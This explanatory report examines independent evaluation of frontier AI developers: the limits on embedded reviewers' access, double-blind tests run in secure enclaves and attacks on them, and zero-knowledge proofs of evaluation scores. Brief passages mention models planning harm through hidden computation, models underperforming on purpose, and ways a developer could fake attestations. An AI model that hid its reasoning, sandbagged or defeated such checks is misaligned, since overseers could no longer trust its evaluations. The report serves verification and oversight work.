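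| Narrow reviews for Anthropic, such as SecureBio's | Whatever Anthropic approves | Only what Anthropic approves |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Its own findings, with redactions in narrow categories | Whether they were justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions |

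Apollo's right to discuss redactions is a clear improvement on the summer pilot, but its access is less impressive. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and will choose which employees Apollo can speak to. Transluce can see only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not a neutral observer, but it took these terms from the announcements.

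At OpenAI, METR will set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one large training run and under access arrangements that both sides agree on. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed in October. Whoever decides what reviewers study can influence their conclusions without interfering with their work, much as Larkfield could get a model approved by moving the threshold. A finding of no serious misalignment in one run would be little evidence about other runs.

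In September, Sam Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz thinks the November agreements fall short of that pledge, but welcomes them because the partners are credible and the investigations valuable. Mother Jones concludes that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much. These judgments are compatible. Apollo's reports could be informative about the material OpenAI lets it see, but the public should not treat them as an assessment of the rest.

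### When most of the evidence is missing

The five short redactions in the Opus 4.6 report are an easy case, because METR could say they hardly mattered. METR's report of 5 November on the pace of research at Anthropic is a much harder case. It concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of its progress and interviews with researchers.

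Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would expose commercial secrets and show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risk that concerned METR.

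His argument holds for the causes of the speedup but not for the headline figure, which Anthropic allowed METR to publish even though it could also encourage rivals to race. The company evidently thought the public's need to know the pace outweighed that danger. Government and the public can act on the finding but cannot check it, so its credibility depends almost entirely on METR's. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but his agreement is weaker support than it seems, since he had seen the same internal data and a company preparing to sell shares may not mind a report that it is speeding up.

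Companies can also limit what a joint report discloses. When METR published its pooled conclusion about four developers in May, each company had approved the non-public information that METR could disclose about it.

### What reviewers carry away

A reviewer who works at several companies learns secrets from each. This helps the public, because someone who has seen how one developer tests for sabotage can recognise a weak test at another. It is also the companies' main worry. People familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that companies fear embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. Reviewers, like government staff who later join an AI company, may remember enough to help a rival.

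Companies and reviewers have adopted or discussed several countermeasures:

- **Observers.** Companies have discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams as they work. The two researchers in OpenAI's summer pilot had an escort on site.
- **Exclusivity.** A reviewer embedded at one company could not work inside another at the same time.
- **Controlled devices.** In the summer pilot, the researchers used computers that OpenAI issued and that never left the building.
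- **Walls within the reviewing organisation.** Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work, as the French technology site Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports.
- **Forbidden subjects.** Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because its evaluators may also work for other companies.

Each of these weakens the review in some way. An employee is less likely to criticise the company in front of a colleague, which is why METR wants private interviews. Exclusivity is a problem while few organisations can do this work, and it removes some of the benefit of comparing companies. A wall keeps secrets from the reviewer's colleagues but also stops them from finding mistakes. In the 2025 pilot, a small METR team worked alone at first and later got permission to share its work with the rest of METR's core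 staff.

Withholding a model's architecture from reviewers can affect their conclusion. METR's checklist includes whether a model does an unusually large amount of computation between the words it writes. A model that does could plan something harmful without leaving any trace in its written reasoning. This depends on the architecture, so a reviewer who cannot see it has to accept the company's assurance. Anthropic has said that it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, where they really matter. Secure hardware and cryptography may also let a reviewer check some facts without seeing the underlying secrets.

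Employees need to know what they may tell outside reviewers and what would count as leaking. OpenAI's dismissal of researchers over alleged sharing with METR is disputed, but whatever the facts, staff who fear for their jobs will tell a reviewer less than they know. Clear written permission, such as Anthropic's rule that staff may treat the METR team as colleagues, reduces this fear. Permission helps less if the company also chooses who attends the interview.

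### Who chooses the reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and may not invite back one that publishes harsh findings. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access but know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that it has a downside.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no stake in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Goodfire is a difficult case for any such rule because the companies it might criticise are also its investors and potential customers. Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作* cites a report that OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion this year, and that Goodfire's managers saw more value in selling their technology to several AI developers. Goodfire's refusal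 to sell the company shows some independence. However, OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the arrangement is closer to expert help than to a public review.

Expertise and time also limit what a reviewer can conclude, and a reviewer with unlimited access but too little time could still miss an important document. The Hugging Face investigation was meant to last two days but took six, spread over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. According to Mother Jones, they had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgment than human researchers.

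Reviews also arrive late. METR began its official review of the 2025 pilot report on 20 August and published it on 28 October, 69 days later. The public summary of the summer pilot at OpenAI appeared 72 days after the work ended. A reviewer could shorten the delay by publishing its verdict first and its reasons later, but most of the contracts don't set the timing. METR has asked developers to allow timely publication.

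Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside the largest banks, because a bank, like an AI developer, knows more about its own risks than any outsider. The company admits the comparison is imperfect. METR works at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank examiner works for the regulator, so the bank cannot choose a more lenient one or send one away.

### The accord and the law

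More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter from evaluators asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. Each evaluator still has to get these conditions into its own contract.

Independent evaluation is one of the four safety measures in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September. OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its November agreements. But the accord is a single page, Trump describes it as "morally binding", and it doesn't specify how the reviews should work. A company could satisfy it by choosing its own reviewer, showing them selected documents and approving the summary they publish.

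Illinois will require audits from 2028, whereas California dropped its planned audit requirement from SB 53. A legal duty stops a company from avoiding scrutiny by not inviting an auditor, but it does not by itself make the auditor independent or well informed. The rules would also have to set who appoints the auditor, what the developer must show, and whether the auditor can report a refusal. If Larkfield could appoint its own auditor and choose which scores to hand over, it could obey an audit law and still keep its 58% out of the audit.

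## Evaluations run inside secure hardware

Companies limit what they show outside reviewers partly because reviewers remember what they see. A computer can do the more mechanical part of a review, such as running a fixed test on a model, and then erase everything except the result. A developer and an evaluator can share such a computer if neither they nor the company that owns it can copy what the others put in. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is meant to make this possible by providing an encrypted, hardware-isolated part of a computer that can prove to outsiders which software it runs.

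The developer wants to protect its weights, and the evaluator wants to protect its questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare a model that has already seen the questions to a student who has peeked at an exam paper. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite an earlier study that found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. An evaluator that tests a model through the developer's ordinary interface has to send its questions in readable form. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them, but the developer could still keep them by accident.

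### How an enclave earns trust

Suppose Larkfield rents a computer from a cloud company to run a test. Normally the cloud company could read anything in the computer's memory, or run a different program and return a false result. An enclave on the computer's chip guards against both. The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

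When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. Early enclaves covered only a computer's main processor, but AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer arrangement that also covers the GPUs and encrypts the links between all the processors.

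Encryption keeps the cloud company out, but Larkfield also needs to know what the software inside will do with its weights. A program in the enclave could simply send them to a rival. The chip therefore takes a hash of the software, called a measurement. Each layer measures the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the test program, so the measurements cover everything that runs. The chip then signs a report that lists them. Engineers call the process of checking such a report from a distance remote attestation. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks:

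1. The signature is valid under the manufacturer's certificates.
2. The measurements match those of software that the checker trusts.
3. The report includes a random number that the checker has just supplied, so it can't be a copy of an old one.

A measurement is a long number that proves the software hasn't changed, but not what the software does. With reproducible builds, the programmers publish their source code, and everyone who compiles it gets an identical file and therefore an identical measurement. Larkfield can read the code, compile it and compare the measurements, or leave this to someone it trusts. If anyone has swapped the software, one person can expose the swap by compiling the published code and reporting the mismatch.

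The chip-maker writes the lowest layers and keeps them closed, so nobody else can rebuild them. Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that this adds little risk, because users already rely on the chip-maker's signature. These layers are also the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't alter them to target Larkfield.

### A test that neither side can read

The enclave described so far protects one customer from the cloud company, but a joint test must also protect two customers from each other. Trask, Messing and colleagues illustrate this with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires could agree on a short program that takes both balances, announces who has more, deletes everything and stops. Each would check that the enclave is running that program before sending their balance.

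A test of Larkfield's model would go as follows:

1. Larkfield and the evaluator agree to run a test. They can exchange mock versions of the model and the questions, so that each can write code that will work with the real ones.
2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it. The only special power this gives is the ability to switch it off.
3. Each asks the enclave for a signed report and checks it.
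4. Larkfield sends its weights and the evaluator sends its questions, over encrypted channels that only this enclave can read. Both also send their code.
5. Each reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed output to the agreed recipients, and shuts down.

Reviewing the code is the hardest step, because the code may itself contain trade secrets. The proposed solution lets each side redact the sensitive parts. The enclave then guarantees that the redacted parts use only operations from an approved list, such as addition or multiplication, none of which can send data out. The evaluator doesn't learn how Larkfield's model works, but can be confident that the hidden code won't copy the questions.

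These measures protect the weights and the questions but not the score, which goes to whoever the parties chose, whether that is one of them, both, or the public. If Larkfield wants to keep its 58% score from rivals, the parties must either restrict who receives it or program the enclave to release a less exact result.

### A rehearsal and a prototype

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset for AISI's confidential questions. The enclave used an Nvidia H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud.

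The pilot aimed to find out whether two organisations could agree on a computation and approve it. With everyone on the same call, this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which transferring the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Participants found the technical detail heavy and wanted something as simple as the padlock web browsers show for secure sites. The pilot also left the model's architecture fully visible to the outside researcher, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would for a commercial model.

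A year later, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) described a prototype, built at the University of Cambridge, that was meant for the public as well as the two parties. In the proposed design, the auditor first agrees the test with a regulator. The enclave then runs the test and produces a single combined result. It also signs an attestation, which here means a statement that a particular test, run on a particular model, gave that result. The attestation identifies the model and the test by their hashes, and the enclave publishes it in a public log. A further step lets users check that they are talking to the model that the enclave tested.

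The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU. To fit the model into memory, the team quantised it to 4 bits, meaning that they stored each weight with less precision. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language, and repeated the tests on ordinary machines. Speed is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

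| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, unquantised model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU ($5.80 / $0.12) according to figures from Schnabl and colleagues, although they state 21.7 times. Their stated ratio matches the four-core run without an enclave ($2.61 / $0.12). Most of the slowdown came from working without a GPU, since the enclave slowed the four cores by only about 10%. The enclave roughly doubled the cost of the four-core run because it needed a larger machine.

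A short test costs very little in an enclave, even at 48 times the GPU cost. If Larkfield's 200 questions each needed a 500-token answer, the enclave would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80, compared with 8 minutes and 12 cents on the GPU. But AI agents can work for hours and write far more. At 1.84 tokens a second, one enclave would need about 21 months to produce 100 million tokens.

GPU enclaves remove most of this penalty. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of less than 5% extra computing. Model size is a harder limit. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of them. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that enclaves could not span several GPUs. Nvidia's newer setup can, but Trask, Messing and colleagues still list clusters of many machines as future work.

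Quantising a model to fit an enclave can also change the finding. The unquantised Llama scored 58.9% in the table of results, although the text also gives 54.6%, so the quantised version lost between three and eight points. Larkfield's margin below its threshold is two points, so a three-point loss could make a model that would have scored 62% unquantised look safe. The enclave would correctly certify the lower score, and the log would record that the model was quantised, but a reader who saw only the score would be misled.

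### Google's model and a secret test

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test with real secrets on both sides. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI verification, ran the test in an H100 enclave in Google's cloud. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

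AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's responses, so they saw much more than a score. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses. Google therefore had no way to check the grading. The August announcement and the later paper describe the method but don't report how the model did, so the public learned nothing about the model's safety.

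Trask, Messing and colleagues admit three gaps in the protection:

- **Hidden code.** Running Gemini with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code, and the list of approved operations did not cover all of it. Google told AVERI, which accepted this.
- **Software that outsiders can't reproduce.** The source of the enclave's operating system is open, and outsiders have validated the process for building it. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical copy and compare measurements.
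- **Google in the chain of verification.** Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report.

These gaps matter more together than separately. The usual argument for an enclave is that the cloud company and the chip-maker would have to collude to cheat a customer. In this test, the cloud company belonged to the same corporate group as the model's developer, from which AVERI needed to protect its questions. Google also supplied code that AVERI couldn't read and vouched for the enclave that ran it. There is no sign that Google looked at the questions, and it had little to gain by cheating in a demonstration. But AVERI was still relying partly on Google's word, which the enclave was supposed to make unnecessary.

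Trask, Messing and colleagues write that the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review, rather than computing cost. Standard contracts and ready-made software could reduce that work. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards.

### Releasing only a verdict

An enclave can also hide the score from everyone, including the evaluator. Larkfield and its evaluator would approve a program that counts the correct answers, compares the total with 120 and outputs either "below" or "not below". The measurement would let both confirm in advance that the program had no instruction to release the total. For Larkfield's 116 correct answers, the program would output "below", and the total would disappear when the enclave shut down.

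No one has reported using an enclave this way for a dangerous-capability evaluation, but such an evaluation would have the same form as the millionaires' program. Whether it would work depends on three details.

The enclave has to do the grading itself. A program can easily mark multiple-choice questions, but written answers need a judge. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes a set of AI models that grade responses automatically, and in principle these could run inside an enclave. But nobody would read the answers. In the Cambridge prototype, the enclave's score rose from 51.4% to 57.4% after the team excluded answers that their program couldn't parse. An enclave that reported only a verdict would have counted those formatting failures as a lack of knowledge, and it would count refusals or deliberate underperformance the same way. The program could reduce this danger by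 also reporting how many answers were unreadable or refusals. This would reveal a little more, but readers would know when to distrust a reassuring verdict.

The threshold also has to stay fixed, because verdicts at a series of chosen thresholds can reveal the exact score. For a 200-question test, eight runs would be enough to find it if the model gave the same answers each time. An enclave can't prevent this by counting its own runs, since it starts with empty memory every time, so the parties would have to record every run outside it.

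Such a record would also stop Larkfield from repeating a test until it passed. In the Cambridge design, each enclave publishes a report when it starts and another with the result. An opening report without a result would suggest an abandoned run, although it does not identify the model. The design also assumes that nobody blocks the enclave's messages, but the machine's owner could.

Finally, someone must decide who receives the verdict. If Larkfield is the only recipient, it can keep quiet about a bad verdict. If the enclave sends the verdict straight to a public log, Larkfield learns it at the same time as everyone else.

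A narrow output also limits how much information hidden code can leak. A verdict carries at most 1 bit, whether about the score, the weights or the questions. An exact score out of 200 carries fewer than 8 bits. Two hundred written answers could contain the full text of a test, so whoever receives them has to trust or inspect the code that produced them.

### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed that someone who tampers with a machine can extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, SecurityWeek reported. Their attack, called TEE.fail, uses a device placed between the processor and the memory to record the encrypted traffic. It exploits the fact that the encryption always turns the same data at the same location into the same pattern. Trask, Messing and colleagues later claimed that a cloud company could not recover an enclave's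 data even by physically inspecting the memory, which understates what an attacker with access to the machine can do.

The TEE.fail attack is cheap and takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), although the attacker must also control the computer's operating system. The Hacker News (2025) noted that two similar attacks had appeared weeks earlier, but that TEE.fail was the first to work on newer DDR5 memory. In some cases the team extracted signing keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted, and could then defeat Nvidia's GPU protection too. The Gemini test relied on Intel's TDX technology, as did some of the enclaves the team broke, though this is not evidence that anyone tampered with Google's machine.

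SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to fix the problem. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chip-makers have moved towards enclaves that run with very little slowdown but are less resistant to physical attack. Customers must therefore trust both the chip-maker and the cloud company, which has to guard the building.

For an evaluation, a stolen signing key is worse than a leak, because a dishonest developer with the key from one genuine chip could run any program on an unprotected computer and sign a report saying that an enclave had run the approved test. Larkfield could buy a machine with a genuine chip, take it apart in private to extract the key, and certify any score. A valid signature shows that the key came from a genuine chip, but not where the chip was or who could open the case. An attestation from a machine in the developer's own building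 is therefore much weaker evidence than one from a site that an independent party controls.

Moving the test to machines the developer doesn't control protects the evaluator but worries the developer. Google, for example, would have reason to hesitate before putting its best model on a competitor's machines if someone with physical access might be able to extract the weights. A site that the two parties guard jointly would suit both better, though it would be less convenient than renting a machine in the cloud.

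Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a result harder to fake, because a cheat would have to break every enclave the reader trusts, but it also makes a leak more likely, because a thief needs to break only one to get the weights and questions. Repeating the test makes sense when the model's weights are already public. For a model that a hostile state would like to steal, a single well-guarded machine is probably safer.

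Researchers have found ways to attack an enclave without physical access, either by inferring secrets from its behaviour (through side channels) or by interfering with it from the surrounding software. When chip-makers fix such a flaw, a checker can refuse reports from machines without the fix. But the fix doesn't show whether anyone used the flaw before it was discovered, so a published attestation can later lose credibility. Larger models that run on a cluster of GPUs may add further leaks. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between the GPUs could reveal proprietary details of an AI system.

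### What a member of the public can check

The parties to a test check the enclave before they hand over their secrets. Everyone else arrives later and depends on what the parties publish. The Cambridge design and the Gemini test differ greatly in this respect:

| Question | Cambridge design | Gemini test |
|---|---|---|
| Did a genuine chip sign the report? | Anyone can check the signature in the log | The parties checked, through Google's services |
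| Which software ran? | Anyone can rebuild it and compare | Nobody outside Google can check all of it |
| Which model and questions went in? | The log gives their hashes | The paper names them |
| What was the result? | The log gives it | Unpublished |

Even with the Cambridge log, a member of the public can complete only two of Bicakci's three checks. The enclave has already shut down, so nobody can send it a new random number, and readers have to rely on the log for the date. Few readers will rebuild an operating system themselves, but they can rely on any competent person who has done so, while readers of an outside reviewer's report have to rely on someone the developer invited.

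The hash of a secret test lets readers confirm that two models faced the same questions, so their scores are comparable. If the auditor publishes the test after retiring it, readers can also check that it matches the hash. Until then, they can't tell whether the questions were any good and must trust the regulator who approved them. A hash of the weights identifies the model the enclave tested, but it doesn't show that the company has deployed that model.

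Bicakci makes the same distinction for public agencies that use AI to score grant applications. Remote attestation can show that the approved model and scoring rules processed an unaltered application, but not that the decision was fair. In Larkfield's case, a sound attestation would rule out a faked test run or a doctored score, provided nobody had broken the chip. People who have seen the evidence would still have to judge the threshold and the elicitation. Trust in the chip is a separate problem, which cryptographers try to avoid with proofs that need no special hardware but take far more computing.

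## Zero-knowledge proofs of evaluation results

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Larkfield could use one to show the public that its model scored below 60%, while keeping the weights and the exact score of 58% secret. Anyone could check the proof on an ordinary computer. Unlike a report from a secure enclave, it would not depend on a chip-maker's signature or a guarded building.

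Scientific American illustrates zero-knowledge proofs with a photograph of a large crowd. Alice wants to show Bob that she has found a man called Charlie without giving away where he is. She covers the photograph with a sheet of cardboard that has a small hole showing only Charlie's face. The sheet is so large that Bob can't tell which part of the photograph is behind the hole.

### Four properties

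The person who makes a proof is the prover, and anyone who checks it is a verifier. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties that a proof about an AI model should have.

Completeness means that if the statement is true, an honest prover can make a proof that an honest verifier will accept. Soundness means that if the statement is false, a cheating prover has a negligible chance of getting a proof accepted. In most practical systems, soundness depends on the prover being unable to do calculations far beyond the reach of any real computer.

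A zero-knowledge proof shows the verifier only that the statement is true. The proof is also succinct if its size and the time needed to check it grow more slowly than the original calculation. Otherwise, a member of the public might need as many graphics processors as Larkfield to check its claim.

### From weights to a verdict

Larkfield would build its proof in five steps:

1. It publishes a commitment to its weights, so that it can't switch models later.
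2. It turns the model's arithmetic into constraints, which are equations that each step of the calculation must satisfy.
3. It proves that the committed weights produced each answer.
4. It proves that it graded each answer correctly.
5. It proves the total, or a fact about the total.

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) explain the second step in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*. Any computation can be rewritten as additions and multiplications of whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime number, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock. Some operations in a neural network don't fit this form well, so for those the prover shows that each input and its output appear together in a table of correct pairs.

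The rewritten calculation is called a circuit, C. For a question x, Larkfield proves that it knows secret values w for which C(x, w) = y, where y is the model's answer. The secret values include the weights and all the intermediate results.

A test of ten multiple-choice questions shows how the last two steps work. Suppose the numbers wrap around at 97 (real systems use far larger primes). On the first question the model chose option 3, but the correct answer was option 1, so the difference d is 2. The mark m must be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two constraints enforce this, with the help of an extra number h that Larkfield supplies:

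m = 1 − d × h

d × m = 0

If the answer is correct, d is 0 and the first equation makes m equal 1. If it is wrong, the second equation makes m equal 0, and Larkfield has to find an h for which d × h = 1. Here h is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. Larkfield therefore can't claim a mark the model didn't earn or, more importantly for a safety test, hide one the model did earn.

Suppose the model gets five answers right and the threshold T is six. Larkfield could prove either of two statements:

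- **The score is s.** "The committed model earned exactly 5 marks on these questions."
- **The score is below T.** "The committed model earned fewer than 6 marks on these questions."

The first statement reveals the score, however good the cryptography is, because the score is part of the statement. To prove the second, Larkfield keeps s secret and shows that T − 1 − s is not negative by writing it with three binary digits. For a score of 5, the number is 6 − 1 − 5 = 0, or 000 in binary. If the model had scored 7, the number would be −2, which wraps around to 95. Three binary digits only go up to 7, so Larkfield couldn't make the proof.

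A verifier who accepts the second proof knows that the score is between 0 and 5, but not which of those six scores it is. The weights, answers and marks also stay secret.

A real model needs billions of constraints, and a verifier can't check them one by one because the values are secret. The prover therefore encodes the values in a polynomial and commits to it. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so a false one will almost certainly fail a check at a random point. With a degree of one million and 2¹²⁸ possible points, the chance of missing the difference is about 3 in 10³³.

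Scaramuzza and colleagues describe how the prover can take the point from a hash whose output it can't predict, computed from the earlier messages, so the verifier doesn't have to choose the point in a live exchange. One published proof then works for every reader. Cryptographers call a succinct proof of this kind a zk-SNARK.

### The first general system

Early researchers usually designed their proofs for one type of model. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, presented what they called the first complete demonstration of evaluation proofs for arbitrary machine-learning models. Their software, ezkl, takes a model in a standard file format and generates the constraints automatically. They tried it on models ranging from simple statistics to a small language model:

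| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 13 KB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 15 KB |
| LSTM, an older type of sequence model | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 41 KB |
| Image generator | 1.07 million | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 1.9 MB |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 0.7 MB |

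Proving a single token from the language model, nanoGPT, took 46 minutes, and the file used to make the proofs took up 219 gigabytes. The image generator had four times as many parameters but took only a twentieth of the time, because proving time depends mainly on how many operations a model performs. At nanoGPT's rate, a 500-token answer would take 16 days to prove one token at a time. However, the model can generate the whole answer first, and several computers can then prove different tokens at once.

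South and colleagues also considered how to combine the proofs for a whole test. The method that takes the least computation is to publish them as a bundle, together with the model's answers. Readers can then calculate any statistic, and might notice, for example, that a face-recognition system with high overall accuracy does worse on some groups of people. A bundle would be a poor choice for Larkfield, because readers could work out the 58% score and the answers to virology questions might help an attacker.

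The developer can also make one proof that all the smaller proofs are valid, but this still lists the answers. To keep them secret, the developer needs a further proof that also covers the grading and reveals only the chosen result. South and colleagues give accuracy as an example of such a result, and Larkfield could instead reveal only that its accuracy is below 60%. This takes more computing, and somebody has to check the grading code.

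South and colleagues suggest a "predict, then prove" approach, in which the model answers at normal speed and the proof follows minutes or days later. Larkfield could therefore announce its verdict at once, along with the commitment to its weights, and publish the proof when it was ready.

Customers could also ask for proofs of selected answers after the model's release, to check that the company was still using the model it had tested. Qu, Sun and colleagues warn in *zkGPT* that a provider might secretly use a smaller model to save money. If Larkfield used a different model for 1% of requests, an auditor who demanded proofs for 300 random requests would have about a 95% chance of catching it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

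### What proofs cost in 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular language model produced a particular reply. Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* had described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models in February, but that view was out of date by the time FlashProve was released.

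FlashProve has generated proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on a single H100 graphics processor. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Making the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as running the model normally. That is too much computation for most commercial requests, but a company could manage it for an occasional safety test.

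Attestable, an Israeli start-up, had announced a similar system in August. Calcalist's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* reported that the company wants AI developers and governments to use its proofs to check each other's conduct. Attestable's technical post, quoted in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, gives speeds of 53 to 77 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, also on one H100. These are the company's own figures, which it calls "alpha results". When noze reviewed the post on 12 August, Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the test, as they can with FlashProve, whose code Anthropic has published.

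| System | What it has proved | Reported speed | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Replies from Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 110 tokens per second | About 17 seconds per 1,024-token request |
| Attestable, August 2026 (company figures) | Output from Gemma 4 31B | 53 to 77 tokens per second | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT, October 2026 | The main operations of models with up to 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the largest, on a 512-token sequence | Under 0.5 seconds |
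| ZK-DeepSeek, November 2025 | Separate components of a 671-billion-parameter model | 57 hours for one matrix multiplication | About 0.3 seconds |

The size of the model in a paper can be misleading. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, adapted the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 for zero-knowledge proofs, but reported timings only for individual components. The multiplication that took 57 hours to prove is one of many that the model performs. But about 95% of that time went on the part of the proof that concerns the weights, which Wang's method can reuse, so proving the multiplication again with new inputs should take closer to two and a half hours. Wang generated the proofs on ordinary processors and expected graphics processors to be much faster.

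Many of these systems round the model's numbers because fractions are awkward to express as constraints. Liang and colleagues prove results for a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers. Wang converted DeepSeek's weights and calculations to large whole numbers and approximated some very rare values, which increased the model's size from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes. Attestable rounds the numbers in its matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers.

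Rounding can change a model's score, as in the Cambridge enclave prototype, though the change may be small with integers as large as Wang's. Before relying on a proof, Larkfield would need to run the same questions on the original and rounded models and report how many answers changed. It would also need to show that the rounded copy came from the model it planned to release.

### The cost of a 500-question test

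FlashProve's published rate gives a rough idea of what a whole evaluation would cost. Suppose a test has 500 questions and each question and answer together come to 1,024 tokens:

- **Tokens:** 500 × 1,024 = 512,000
- **Time to make the proofs:** 512,000 / 110 = about 4,655 seconds, or 78 minutes
- **Time including the commitment:** 78 + 39 = 117 minutes on one graphics processor
- **Total size of the proofs:** 500 × 18.78 MB = about 9.4 GB

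A reader could check the proofs in several hours on a single processor thread. A computer with 24 threads could check 24 proofs at a time, at about 21 seconds each, and finish in about seven minutes if the checks didn't slow each other down. Most people wouldn't download 9.4 gigabytes to check a company's safety claim, but a newspaper or university easily could.

If the model reasoned at length before answering and used 20,000 tokens per answer, the proofs would take about 25 hours at the same rate. They would probably also take longer for a frontier model with more active parameters than Maverick.

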